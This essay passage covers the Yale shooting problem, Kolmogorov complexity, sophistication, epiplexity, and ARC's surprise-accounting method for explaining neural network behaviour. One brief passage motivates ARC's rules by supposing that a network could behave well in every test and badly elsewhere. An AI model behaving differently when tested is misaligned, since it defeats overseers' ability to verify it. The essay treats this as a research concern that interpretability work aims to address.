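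Goldszmidt and Pearl also let the person writing a rule give it a strength, just as the writer set the priorities in the earlier systems. Strengths don't affect the conclusion about whether penguins fly, because the system always places the penguin rule above the bird rule it conflicts with. They do determine whether the system concludes that Nixon is a pacifist. A pacifist Nixon breaks the Republican rule and a non-pacifist Nixon breaks the Quaker rule, so the system chooses the conclusion that breaks the weaker rule, and equal strengths produce a tie.

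### The Yale shooting problem

Most facts don't change when something happens. Eating breakfast, for example, doesn't put a person back to sleep. Listing every such non-effect would take an enormous number of axioms, which is called the frame problem. Researchers hoped to solve it with one default rule, that facts persist unless something abnormal happens. Hanks and McDermott tested this rule on a very short story, and the revised journal version of their paper is *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987).

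A man, whom later authors call Fred, is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots at him. A shot from a loaded gun kills, and the default rule is that facts persist over time. Everyone concludes that the gun stays loaded during the wait and that Fred dies, which breaks the default once, because he does not stay alive. In another story, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait for no known reason and Fred survives, which also breaks the default once. The two stories have the same number of violations, and default logic gives two extensions. Hanks and McDermott found this surprising because there is only one default rule, which here conflicts with itself.

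One early repair was to assume that abnormal events happen as late as possible. This rules out the story in which the gun becomes unloaded, but it fails in an example from the computer scientist Henry Kautz. A driver parks a car and returns much later to find it gone. The repaired logic implies that the car disappeared at the last possible moment, though there is no reason in the story to prefer that moment. Hanks and McDermott had already objected that such repairs are justified backwards. People first decide which story is right and then look for an axiom that selects it, so "the real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion".

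We can see what is missing by counting the bits needed to encode each story. Suppose first that every fact has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing at each step, whatever else happens. Encoding a change takes about 10 bits, and encoding a fact that persists takes almost none. Fred's death and the unloading of the gun then take about 10 bits each. Now suppose that the chance of a change depends on its causes. Given a shot from a loaded gun, Fred's death is certain and takes no bits, while a gun unloading itself still takes about 10.

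If every change adds the same number of bits, the shortest message can also be plainly wrong. In an example Grünwald takes from Andrew Baker, someone shoots a turkey that may or may not have been walking, and dead turkeys do not walk. If the turkey was walking, two facts change, because it dies and it stops walking. If it was standing still, only the first changes. Choosing the shortest message therefore means concluding that the turkey was standing still before the shot, although we don't know whether it was.

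| Story | Bits if every change costs the same | Bits if the cost depends on causes |
|---|---|---|
| Gun stays loaded, Fred dies | 10 | 0 |
| Gun unloads itself, Fred lives | 10 | 10 |
| Walking turkey dies and stops walking | 20 | 0 |
| Standing turkey dies | 10 | 0 |

With code lengths based on causes, Fred dies and the turkey's earlier behaviour remains unknown, as it should. In Kautz's example, the car's disappearance takes 10 bits to encode no matter when it happens, so there is no reason to prefer the last moment.

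### Bits or causes

Grünwald's 1998 thesis explains why counting violations failed. If a default fails with probability ε < 1/2, independently of everything else, a story in which it fails takes log2((1 − ε)/ε) more bits than one in which it holds. Removing a violation therefore always shortens the message. But when two stories break different defaults, which one has the shorter message depends on the values of ε, which the logic does not specify. Grünwald proves that the stories a logic of this kind prefers are exactly those that are most probable for some choice of these values. The proof assumes that violations are independent, but in the Yale story they are not, because Fred's death is improbable in general but almost certain once someone has fired a loaded gun at him.

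Here, scoring in bits without causal information gives a tie, while causal information alone is enough to get the right answer. The maximum-entropy method has the same weakness as bit scoring, in a more sophisticated form. Goldszmidt and colleagues report that it fails on the Yale problem because it does not respond to causal information. Goldszmidt and Pearl later added causal rules to their ranking functions.

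Grünwald demonstrates this with a theory adapted from Pearl's work on causation. Each fact has an equation that gives its value in terms of its causes. Normally, for example, Fred is alive at one moment if he was alive at the moment before. An action replaces the equation for the fact it acts on and leaves the others alone. Firing the loaded gun replaces Fred's equation with "Fred is not alive". Nobody does anything to the gun during the wait, so its equation is unchanged and it remains loaded. Only the intended story satisfies all the equations, so we never have to compare stories by length.

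Given enough data, description length could to some extent find the causal model itself. Suppose we have records of 1,000 shots, half of them from loaded guns, and the victims died in exactly those cases. Recording the deaths without reference to the guns takes about 1,005 bits, but using separate counts for loaded and unloaded guns reduces this to 18, so MDL would certainly detect the dependence. However, if we record the deaths first and then use them to encode which guns were loaded, the whole message is just as long. To find out which is the cause, we need further information, such as the order of events or an experiment in which someone loads or unloads the guns.

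The thesis keeps these subjects largely apart. Its first two parts cover MDL, and the third covers reasoning about action, which Grünwald describes as not directly related to MDL. An epilogue connects them. In the third part, he calls the causal approach "the clear winner" among the original proposals for handling persistence. He had already reinterpreted much of the field in terms of causal networks in an earlier report, *Causation, explanation and nonmonotonic temporal reasoning* (Grünwald, 1997). There he proved his theory equivalent to two rival causal approaches on large classes of problems and gave examples outside those classes where it did better.

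Grünwald also argues that researchers had used defaults for two purposes without separating them. Some defaults describe how the world usually behaves, for instance that parked cars stay where they are. Violating such a rule is a surprise, which makes sense to measure in bits. Other defaults are shorthand. Someone who writes that loading a gun makes it loaded, and lists no other effects, means that there are none. Grünwald holds that this second use has nothing to do with probability. It needs a convention for filling in what the author left out, and he doubts that any convention would seem natural to everyone. In coding terms, the convention is part of what sender and receiver agree on before the first message.

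## Shortest programs and the separation of structure from noise

In the examples so far, somebody chose a list of hypotheses in advance, such as biased coins, polynomials or rules about birds, and any pattern outside the list counted as noise. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found a measure that needs no such list, because it allows every computer program as a description.

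### The length of the shortest program

A universal machine is a computer or programming language that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine print x and halt. Switching to another universal machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that is the same for all strings.

*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) describes how complexity varies between strings. A string of 10,000 ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it. The first 10,000 binary digits of pi also have low complexity, although they look patternless. Most strings have a complexity close to their length, since there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time fall in between, at about 0.47 bits per toss, which is also the average under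 the best code for that coin.

No program can compute K(x) for every string. If one could, we could write a second program that goes through all strings in order, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity is at least a million. If this program took 10,000 bits, plus about 40 bits for the number one million, then a program of about 10,040 bits would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. If the program were longer, we could get the same contradiction by replacing the million with a larger number. The argument resembles Berry's paradox, in which "the smallest number that nobody can describe in under twenty words" is itself a description of that number in under twenty words.

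A program can approach K(x) from above by running all programs side by side and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This length eventually reaches K(x), but we cannot tell when it has, because a shorter program that is still running might print x later. In practice, people use the length of the output of a compressor such as gzip as an upper bound.

### Solomonoff's weights

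Solomonoff wanted to predict how a sequence continues. He considered every program whose output begins with the data x and gave each one a weight that halves with every extra bit:

M(x) = sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. M(x) is the chance that the machine prints x first if we feed it coin tosses as its program. The probability that the next symbol is a is then M(xa)/M(x).

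For example, suppose the data are 1,000 digits that alternate between 0 and 1. One program alternates forever. Another alternates for 1,000 digits and then prints only ones. The second program is longer because it must contain the number 1,000 and an extra instruction. If that takes 20 more bits, its prediction gets about a million times less weight. Both programs fit the data perfectly, so this difference comes entirely from their length.

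This method makes few mistakes on any sequence that some program can generate. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a general bound on the error of forecasts that average over weighted hypotheses. If the true sequence has weight w, the probabilities given to wrong symbols add up to at most ln(1/w), even over an infinite sequence. A sequence with a 100-bit program has a weight of at least 2^-100, so its total is at most about 69.

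M(x) is uncomputable too, although *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) points out that computable functions can approximate it ever more closely. It also has the same drawback as the mixture of family trees, since nobody can read a weighted sum of infinitely many programs as an explanation. We can avoid this by taking only the program with the largest weight, which is the shortest one.

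### Long programs with nothing to explain

For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program usually just contains the results and prints them. It is about 1,000 bits long, though the data contain nothing to explain. Grünwald and Vitányi contrast this with a record of planetary positions. A short program for that record contains the law of gravity, some starting values and the measurement errors. K(x) counts all these bits together, so a high value may mean a rich structure or a lot of noise.

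Kolmogorov suggested how to separate the two in talks he gave in 1974. The model is a finite set S of strings that includes x, and it explains x if x is an ordinary member of the set. To describe x, we first give a program that lists the members of S, which takes K(S) bits, and then the position of x in the list, which takes log2 |S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. The total is

K(S) + log2 |S|.

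This is the two-part code of MDL with every computable set as a hypothesis. It can't be shorter than K(x) by more than a constant, because the two parts together form a program for x.

The string in the earlier example has 1,000 digits, of which 900 are ones, and no further pattern. We treat its length as known and do not count the few bits of fixed program text.

| Set that contains x | Bits for the set | Bits for the position of x | Total |
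|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 1,000 digits | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Strings with exactly 900 ones | 10 | 464 | 474 |
| One of 2^100 equal parts of that set | 110 | 364 | 474 |
| Only x | 474 | 0 | 474 |

The set of all strings leaves out the only regularity in x, its number of ones, while the set that contains only x specifies every digit as if it were a regularity. Stating the number of ones adds 10 bits to the first part of the description and removes 536 bits from the second. After that, further detail about x makes the set smaller but adds as many bits to the first part as it removes from the second.

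Kolmogorov's structure function describes this trade-off. For each number of bits α, it gives the smallest value of log2 |S| among the sets S that contain x and have K(S) of at most α. In the example, it falls from 1,000 to 464 over the first 10 bits, then by one bit for each bit added, reaching zero at 474. For a string of 900 ones followed by 100 zeros, it drops to zero almost at once because a short program prints the string. Such exceptions are rare, for the same reason that few runs of coin tosses can be compressed.

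A set is a sufficient statistic for x if its two-part total is as short as K(x), up to a constant. In the table this holds for every set except the first. The simplest such set is the minimal sufficient statistic, and its complexity is the sophistication of x. Here it is the set of strings with exactly 900 ones, so x has a complexity of 474 bits but a sophistication of about 10. For a million digits with 900,000 ones, the complexity would be about 469,000 bits and the sophistication about 20. A string of fair coin tosses and a string of ones both have a sophistication close to zero, although the coin tosses have the highest possible complexity and the ones almost the lowest.

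Grünwald and Vitányi illustrate the idea with a picture of rain. A sender could transmit only what kind of rain it shows and let the receiver place the drops at random. The new picture would differ from the original in every drop but have the same properties.

The computer scientist Moshe Koppel introduced the word "sophistication" in the 1980s for a version that uses programs instead of sets. His programs had to be total, meaning they halt on every input. *Meaningful Information* explains that the results for sets also hold for this version, to within a logarithmic number of bits.

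### Why the total matters

A set S can be a poor model of x even when x is an ordinary member of S, meaning that no program given S can single x out in fewer than about log2 |S| bits. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) give an example in *Algorithmic statistics*. Let x be a random string of n digits, and let S contain all strings of n digits except one other random string, y. Then x is an ordinary member of S, but describing S takes n bits because it requires naming y, which has nothing to do with x. Describing x through S therefore takes 2n bits in total, although x alone takes only n. They prove that whenever a model wastes bits like this, a simpler model exists that describes x just as well.

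The total also gives a practical way to compare models. If several scientists propose models for the same data, each with a program that lists the set S, anyone can add the program's length to log2 |S| and compare the sums. Nobody can compute whether x is an ordinary member of a set, so a scientist whose model leaves nothing unexplained cannot prove that it does.

However, the total description length does not always favor one model over another. For example, a random string belongs both to the set of all strings of its length that share its left half and to the set of those that share its right half. These sets have the same complexity and size, but they contain entirely different information about the string. The simplest sufficient statistic here is the set of all strings of that length, which uses neither half.

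Strings with high sophistication are also hard to find. *Algorithmic Statistics* (Gács, Tromp and Vitányi) studies strings for which no sufficient statistic is simpler than the string itself. Such strings exist, but nobody can identify a specific one. Chaitin proved that any given system of axioms cannot prove that the complexity of any particular string exceeds a certain limit, and the same holds for sophistication. According to *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits, whereas the largest AI models contain terabytes.

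### Models that describe which programs halt

The main objection to minimal sufficient statistics comes from within the theory. Vereshchagin and Shen describe a way to construct sufficient statistics for any string without considering what the string is like.

Let x be a string with a complexity of k bits. We run all programs of up to k bits in parallel and, whenever one halts, add its output to a list if it is new. The finished list has about 2^k strings, including x. Suppose about 2^j of them come after x, and we divide the list into blocks of 2^j strings. Enough strings follow x to fill its block, so that block is complete. There are about 2^(k−j) blocks, so identifying the one that contains x takes k − j bits, and giving the position of x within it takes j bits. The total is k bits, so the block is a sufficient statistic.

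The strings in a block need have nothing in common except that the programs that print them halted at about the same stage. Anyone who knows the block number can work out how long to run the programs until only about 2^j strings are still missing from the list. By then, every program of up to about k − j bits that ever halts has already halted, so the block number is enough to determine which of these shorter programs halt. No program can determine this for all programs, a result known in computability theory as the undecidability of the halting problem.

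Vereshchagin and Shen show that for every model of x, some block from a list of this kind has a total at least as short, up to a logarithmic number of bits. They imagine someone digitising an old recording covered in dust and scratches. Ideally, the minimal sufficient statistic would contain the original music and the general character of the noise, and the second part of the message would contain the individual scratches. But two different recordings could yield the same model, which would contain information about halting programs. Vereshchagin and Shen write that this "looks like a failure".

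The objection applies to strings with large models, where there would be the most to explain, but not to the string with 900 ones, whose 10-bit model is within the theorems' margin of error. If the structure function drops steeply just before it reaches its lower limit, all models at that point contain nearly the same information, so even a model that looked natural would amount to information about which programs halt.

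Strings like this rarely occur by chance. A random process run by a computer produces a string whose simplest good model takes more than α bits with probability at most about 2^(−α), up to a factor that grows slowly with the string's length. So if the world works like a short program with random inputs, almost everything in it has low sophistication. Both the music and the scratches would then count as random outcomes.

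### Restricting what counts as a model

One reply is to keep the structure function as a description of x and stop expecting its models to be meaningful. Vereshchagin and Shen point out that several seemingly unrelated definitions give the same curve, which suggests that the curve captures something fundamental about a string. But this reply gives up on using the function to find explanations.

Another reply is to allow only certain sets as models. If x is a message that passed through a noisy channel, for example, we might allow only sets of strings that differ from some central string in at most r places. A model then consists of a guess at the original message and a limit on the number of errors. The blocks of the list no longer qualify, unless one happens to have this form. Much of the theory still holds if a program can list the allowed sets, if they include the set of all strings of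 each length, and if smaller allowed sets can cover a larger one without too much overlap. But the results are less precise, because the error in the possible shapes of the curve grows from the order of log n bits to the order of √(n log n). For a million digits, ignoring constant factors, that is an increase from about 20 bits to about 4,500.

The restriction can also hide a good explanation. Vereshchagin and Shen construct a string that is an ordinary member of a very simple set but looks as patternless as possible if each model must consist of a central string and a number of errors. So this reply again requires a list of hypotheses, which practical MDL needs and Kolmogorov complexity was supposed to make unnecessary.

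A third reply requires that a short total program, one that halts on every input, can produce the model from x. Vereshchagin and Shen call such models strong. The set of strings with 900 ones is strong because a short total program can take any string, count its ones and list all strings of the same length with that count. The obvious program for finding the block that contains x is not total, because it waits for its input to appear in the list and runs forever on a string that never appears. Strong models are essentially the classes produced by a simple way of sorting strings into non-overlapping classes, such as by their number of ones.

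This requirement separates natural models from blocks in some cases. Alexey Milovanov proved that some strings have a good strong model, but every block for them either is not strong or differs greatly from that model in complexity or size. And if a minimal sufficient statistic is strong, a short total program can produce it from any other sufficient statistic. In terms of the recording, a partly cleaned version is enough to recover the fully cleaned one. But some strings, called "strange", have good models, none of which is strong.

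Strong models exclude programs that never halt, but they still allow programs that take longer than the age of the universe to run. An explanation that slow is useless to us even if it is short.

### Logical depth

Kolmogorov mentioned this drawback in his first paper on complexity. He wrote that some objects might have short programs that all take unrealistically long to run. He announced another paper on the subject but never published it.

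Charles Bennett took up the question with his notion of logical depth. His example is an ephemeris, a table of the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century. The table contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions used to calculate it, so its value lies in the work it saves. Logical depth is meant to measure that work. It should be low for a random string, a string of zeros or a perfect crystal, and high for the digits of pi or a human body.

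He first considered the running time of the shortest program. But a program a few bits longer might be far faster, so the result would depend on accidental features of the machine. His final definition of the depth of x is the running time of the fastest program for x that is almost incompressible, meaning that no description of the program is shorter by s bits or more. A random string has low depth because a program that simply contains it is both fast and incompressible. A program that contains a million digits of pi is also fast, but it is highly compressible, so it doesn't count. The remaining programs have to calculate the digits.

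Depth is closely related to sophistication. Vereshchagin and Shen compare the structure function with a curve that shows how the length of the shortest program for x falls as we allow more running time. After a change of coordinates, the two curves coincide up to a logarithmic error. But this result measures running time on the scale B(1), B(2), ..., where B(i) is the largest number that a program of up to i bits can print. These numbers grow faster than any computable function, so the result doesn't help with computations anyone could carry out.

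### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues put a realistic time limit into the definition of structure. They consider a source of data X and all programs P that can, within a time limit T, both calculate the probability of any possible data set and generate random samples. Among these they choose the program that minimises

|P| + the average of log2(1/P(X)).

This is a two-part code with a time limit. The length of the chosen program is the data's epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), which measures the structure an observer with limited computing time can use. The average number of bits that remain is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what looks like noise to that observer.

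The difference from Kolmogorov complexity is clearest for pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million digits. The output's Kolmogorov complexity is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator, but no efficient observer can use this short description without the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that for observers limited to polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), such strings have almost the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity.

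A time limit can also increase the amount of structure. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited time needs only the rules, because it can simulate every step. An observer with less time does better to learn which shapes emerge, such as gliders that move across the grid, and what happens when they collide. Describing these shapes and collisions takes a longer program than stating the rules. Without a time limit, running a short program on data can never add more complexity than the program's length.

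Finding the best program would mean searching an enormous number of them, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as the programs and estimate how many bits of structure training puts into the weights. Their simpler estimate, which comes from prequential coding, is the total number of extra bits needed to encode the data during training because the network does not yet predict as well as it will at the end. These are like the 5 extra bits that Laplace's rule needs in the coin example.

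This estimate separates structure from noise only heuristically, as its authors acknowledge. A more rigorous method trains a second network on data generated by the first and adds up the differences between their predictions, but it is harder to carry out. The simpler estimate is usually higher, though the two correlate well. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), both require too much computation to guide training from one batch to the next.

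The mathematical guarantees are still modest. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that some data sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the length of the data. They say this lower bound is far below the growth they see in some natural data. They also stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure is useful for any particular task.

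A time limit makes the boundary between structure and noise depend on the observer. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) keeps this dependence and adds a second limit, on the number of parameters the observer may have. This is reasonable for a language model, whose size and computing budget are known. But if the measure is used as a general standard of explanation, two people with different computers can both be right when they disagree about whether the same data contain anything to explain.

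### AlphaZero and a series of programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, without using any human games. A short program could reproduce its neural network exactly. It would contain the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed, which fixes every random choice during training. The network's weights therefore have a very low Kolmogorov complexity for their size. Finzi and colleagues consider it absurd to conclude from this that AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

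The short program is also a poor explanation of how AlphaZero plays. To use it to learn why the network prefers one move to another, we would have to repeat the whole training, which would only reproduce the weights we were trying to explain. A player who wants to understand the move needs facts about positions and threats. These facts follow from the rules of the game, just as the ephemeris follows from the equations of motion, but working them out is most of the effort.

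ARC, the group behind surprise accounting, uses the same example in a 2026 overview of its work, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. ARC wants to estimate how a neural network will behave from its structure instead of from samples of its output, so it needs a way to give the estimating procedure a description of that structure. The overview suggests a series of programs, starting with the short one that repeats the training, in which each program is longer and faster than the one before. Each would be a time-bounded version of sophistication. For the planets, such a series might go from the equations of motion to formulas for the orbits to the full table of positions.

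In such a series, the short program no longer makes the others redundant. But each series has many lengths and running times instead of a single total, so ranking two series would require an exchange rate between bits and time. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed one for single programs, in which doubling the running time counts as much as adding one bit to the length.

It may also be impossible in practice to find the series by studying the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so that no efficient procedure can extract anything from its code beyond which outputs it gives for which inputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, no efficient procedure could recover its structure. ARC therefore plans to record structure as it forms during training. The overview describes many of these ideas as "half-baked" and reports that ARC does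 not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case.

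## Counting the surprises in an explanation of a computation

Anyone who has a program and its inputs can run it and get the outputs, so given the program, its behaviour has almost no further description length. Yet we may have no idea why it behaves that way. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 essay by ARC's executive director, gives the example of a language model, GPT-5.6, solving random mathematics problems. We can run the model and see how often it finds the answer, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing the model's arithmetic.

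MDL doesn't help here because it chooses a hypothesis for some data, and we already have the program. Suppose a complicated circuit outputs TRUE on every input. If the data are its inputs and outputs, MDL selects a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. The simpler circuit describes the outputs well but doesn't explain why the complicated one produces them. ARC therefore measures how surprising the behaviour would be to someone who has not run the program and assumes it has no structure beyond what an explanation describes.

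### Independent until shown otherwise

In a heuristic explanation, we assume that the parts of a computation are unrelated, except for any structure somebody has pointed out, and make a best guess on that basis. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, which Jacob Hilton wrote in 2024, illustrates this with the digits of pi. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but if we treat the digits as random, a tenth is the natural estimate.

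The probabilities in such an estimate represent uncertainty about a calculation. ARC compares them to the odds that a smart gambler with limited computing power would give on a logical fact, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even.

People who study neural networks already reason like this. If one neuron responds to curves in an image and has strong connections to a later neuron that also responds to curves, researchers conclude that the first helps to activate the second. To prove it, they would have to rule out a third neuron that cancels the effect, but in practice they assume there isn't one until someone finds it.

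This assumption works like a default rule, and a cancelling neuron would be an exception to it, as a penguin is to the rule that birds fly. But the conclusion here is a number, so two conflicting considerations can push it in opposite directions instead of producing two extensions, as conflicting default rules do. Taking more structure into account doesn't always improve the estimate. Someone who wants a high estimate could mention only the structure that raises it, much as a credulous reasoner can pick the extension with the desired conclusion. So heuristic explanations also need a score.

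They still lack a formal logic. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), an earlier ARC paper, defines a "heuristic estimator" and lists properties a good one should have. Finding an estimator with all of them was one of the paper's open problems.

ARC's approach also assumes that whenever a computation does something very unlikely according to a simple heuristic estimate, there is a structural reason for it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle. ARC's executive director thinks the principle is very likely to be true, but gives less than even odds to a further assumption, that finding the explanation is not much harder than producing the behaviour.

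### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Surprise accounting uses the formula

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first part counts the coincidences that an explanation relies on, which are facts about the computation that could just as well have been different. A fact that follows from earlier ones adds nothing to this count. The second part is the number of bits needed to encode the behaviour using the probabilities that the explanation assigns to it.

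Hilton's example is a circuit with eight TRUE-or-FALSE inputs. It has two halves with the same layout, and each half receives all eight inputs. In each half, four gates take the inputs in pairs, two gates combine the results in pairs, and one gate combines the last two results. A final gate combines the two halves. Each of these gates is an AND, which outputs TRUE if both of its inputs are TRUE, or an OR, which outputs TRUE if at least one is. Some wires have a NOT gate, which swaps TRUE and FALSE. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

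Without an explanation, each output is as uncertain as a coin toss, so the 256 outputs take 256 bits.

We can start by noticing that the final gate is an OR. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE now takes 0.415 bits and all of them take 106.25. Noticing the OR costs 1 bit, if we assume that AND and OR were equally likely. (This assumption is part of the reference class, and one could choose a different one.)

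Next we can compare the NOT gates in the two halves. Each wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In each of the eight pairs of wires that come directly from the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In each of the other seven pairs, both wires have a NOT gate or neither does. The first gates in the two halves therefore receive opposite values, which is a correlation of −1.

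The correlation after that depends on the gate types. If a gate and its counterpart are of different types, their outputs are also opposite. If they are of the same type, their outputs agree half the time, so the correlation disappears. We haven't yet noticed anything about the types, so we treat both cases as equally likely. The correlation therefore halves to −0.5, then halves again at each of the next two layers. The final gate's two inputs have a correlation of −0.125, so they are slightly less likely to both be FALSE, and the chance of TRUE rises from 75% to about 78%. The 15 comparisons take 15 bits.

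Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the bottom half is the negation of the top half. One of them is always TRUE, so the final OR is too. The seven comparisons take 7 bits and leave nothing unexplained.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
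|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe and saves 15.08, so by itself it lowers the total by only 0.08 bits. But the last step depends on it. Someone who searches for explanations by keeping whatever lowers the total could easily give up at this point. It would be easier to start from the output. The last gate in one half is an AND and the last gate in the other is an OR. Stating this, and that the NOT gates treat their outputs alike, takes only 2 bits. It raises the chance of TRUE to 13/16 and brings the total down to 79.7.

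This matters because ARC wants to find explanations automatically. One plan is to set up a general explanation with many adjustable parameters and tune them to minimise total surprise. Such a search needs some sign of progress.

We can make the comparison without trying all 256 inputs. Suppose we have tried 100 and got TRUE each time. The total is 100 bits with no explanation, 42.5 with the OR gate and 23 with the full pattern. The full pattern is already the best of the three, and from it we can deduce that the other 156 outputs are also TRUE.

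Under this score, a lookup table can count as an explanation. If a network has simply memorised a list of facts, ARC accepts the list as an explanation, provided no other explanation has a lower total. For the circuit, a table of all the outputs totals 256 bits, so it is no better than having no explanation.

### An eight-bit code that explains nothing

Laplace's rule, which predicts each item from the frequencies so far, gives a much shorter encoding of the circuit's outputs. It assigns 256 TRUEs in a row a probability of 1/257, so the outputs take log2 257, or about 8 bits.

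That is 15 bits less than the full explanation, although the code uses no information about the gates. It would encode the outputs of any other circuit that always outputs TRUE in the same 8 bits. MDL would correctly select this code as a description of the outputs, but the code doesn't explain why the circuit produces them.

The code relies on the assumption that outputs we haven't seen will resemble those we have, which ARC does not allow. ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it is derived from the structure of the computation rather than by generalising from cases. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, but we run the network on 100 inputs and get 1 each time. Sampling would now give an estimate of 1. If there are 2^n possible inputs, a mechanistic estimate is only 100/2^n, because it includes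 the 100 known outputs and leaves the estimate for the others at 0.

The same applies to the circuit. Suppose we have noticed only the OR gate and have seen 100 TRUEs. The mechanistic estimate is that 85% of all outputs are TRUE, counting the 100 known ones and three quarters of the other 156. Laplace's rule would give about 99%, which is much closer to the truth, so the ban on generalising from cases makes our estimate less accurate here. To improve it while keeping the ban, we have to find the rest of the pattern.

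The ban exists because a network might behave well in every test and badly elsewhere. ARC also applies it to the network's parts. For example, if two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, we may not assume they are correlated in general. We may still pick inputs at random to decide what to examine, as long as we don't treat them as representative.

Surprise accounting therefore needs a reference class and a rule about which inferences count, as well as the sum of bits. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so applying the rule takes judgement.

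A related problem is that an explanation might just state the answer. "The output is always TRUE" is a very short sentence, so it beats everything in the table if we score explanations by length. But if we count the coincidences it asserts, the total is 256 bits, because we have no reason yet to expect any of the 256 outputs to be TRUE.

ARC had the same difficulty defining a good estimator, since someone could write the right number into the explanation. Its solution is to test the estimator on many randomly chosen questions about the same network, so that one memorised number is not enough. This works when the questions have different answers, but it wouldn't help with the circuit, because the answer to every question about how often its output is TRUE is "always".

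### Comparing surprise with optimisation

ARC judges whether 23 bits is the lowest possible total by comparing it with the amount of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour. Hilton chose the gates of the top half at random, then copied it, negated the copy and joined the two with an OR gate. This fixed 23 yes-or-no choices that would otherwise have been random: the 7 gates of the bottom half, 15 matches between NOT gates, and the final OR. ARC holds that when the two numbers match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

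Hilton noted that his construction might be redundant by accident, and it is. An AND with a NOT on its output does the same as an OR with a NOT on each input, so we can move all the NOT gates in each half back to the inputs without changing any output. This procedure works for every circuit with this layout, so it adds no bits to the count. It leaves 8 pairs of NOT gates to compare instead of 15. Adding the 7 pairs of gates and the final OR gives 16 bits, and the explanation is still complete.

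Hilton made 23 choices where 16 would have been enough, and the 23-bit explanation matched the effort he put in, including the part that made no difference. Such a match is good evidence that an explanation hasn't missed much, but it doesn't prove that the explanation is the shortest.

ARC's *AlgZoo* applies the comparison to trained networks. It is a collection of very small networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, that have each learned a simple task. ARC counts an estimate of a network's accuracy as a full understanding if the estimate's total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network.

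One of the smallest networks has 10 parameters. It reads two numbers, one after the other, and has to report the position of the second largest, which here is the smaller one. It has two internal neurons, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative. The network gives a wrong answer about once in 13,000 times.

We can plot each pair of numbers as a point on a plane, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. The right answer changes at the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal. The network gives one answer when a certain quantity is positive and the other when it is negative. The plane divides into six wedges that meet at the origin, and within each wedge this quantity is

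a × (first number) − b × (second number),

where a and b are positive and differ from wedge to wedge. ARC's explanation takes three kinds of checks:

- ARC first rescales the neurons to put the network into a standard form. This doesn't change the outputs and would work for any network of this kind, so it costs nothing. The signs of the 10 parameters, and whether each of 4 of them is larger or smaller than 1 in size, then take 14 bits. The layout of the wedges follows from these facts at no further cost.
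- Four of the wedges lie away from the diagonal. There the answer is right as long as the correct one of a and b is the larger, which takes 1 bit per wedge, or 4 in total.
- The other two wedges contain the diagonal, so a and b must be almost equal there. They agree to within about 1 part in 2^11, which takes 11 bits per wedge, or 22 in total.

The sum is 40 bits. ARC uses the size of the mismatch between a and b to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the rate it measured. Almost no surprise is left over, so the total is also about 40 bits.

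It is harder to say how many bits of optimisation training used. Training can't have used more bits than it takes to write down the weights, which is 320 if each weight takes 32 bits. ARC considers it plausible that the true number is near 40, since training probably had to make a and b almost equal in the two wedges on the diagonal. But this argument relies on the same feature that supplies 22 of the 40 bits in the explanation, and nobody has measured the optimisation separately. As with the circuit, some of the count is also redundant. Swapping the two neurons gives a network that works identically, so we could save one bit on the signs.

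The comparison is more useful for ruling explanations out. Checking the wedges one by one works for a network this small, but the number of such regions grows exponentially with depth. For a much deeper network, the checks would take far more bits than the weights, so they would not count as a full understanding even if every check were correct.

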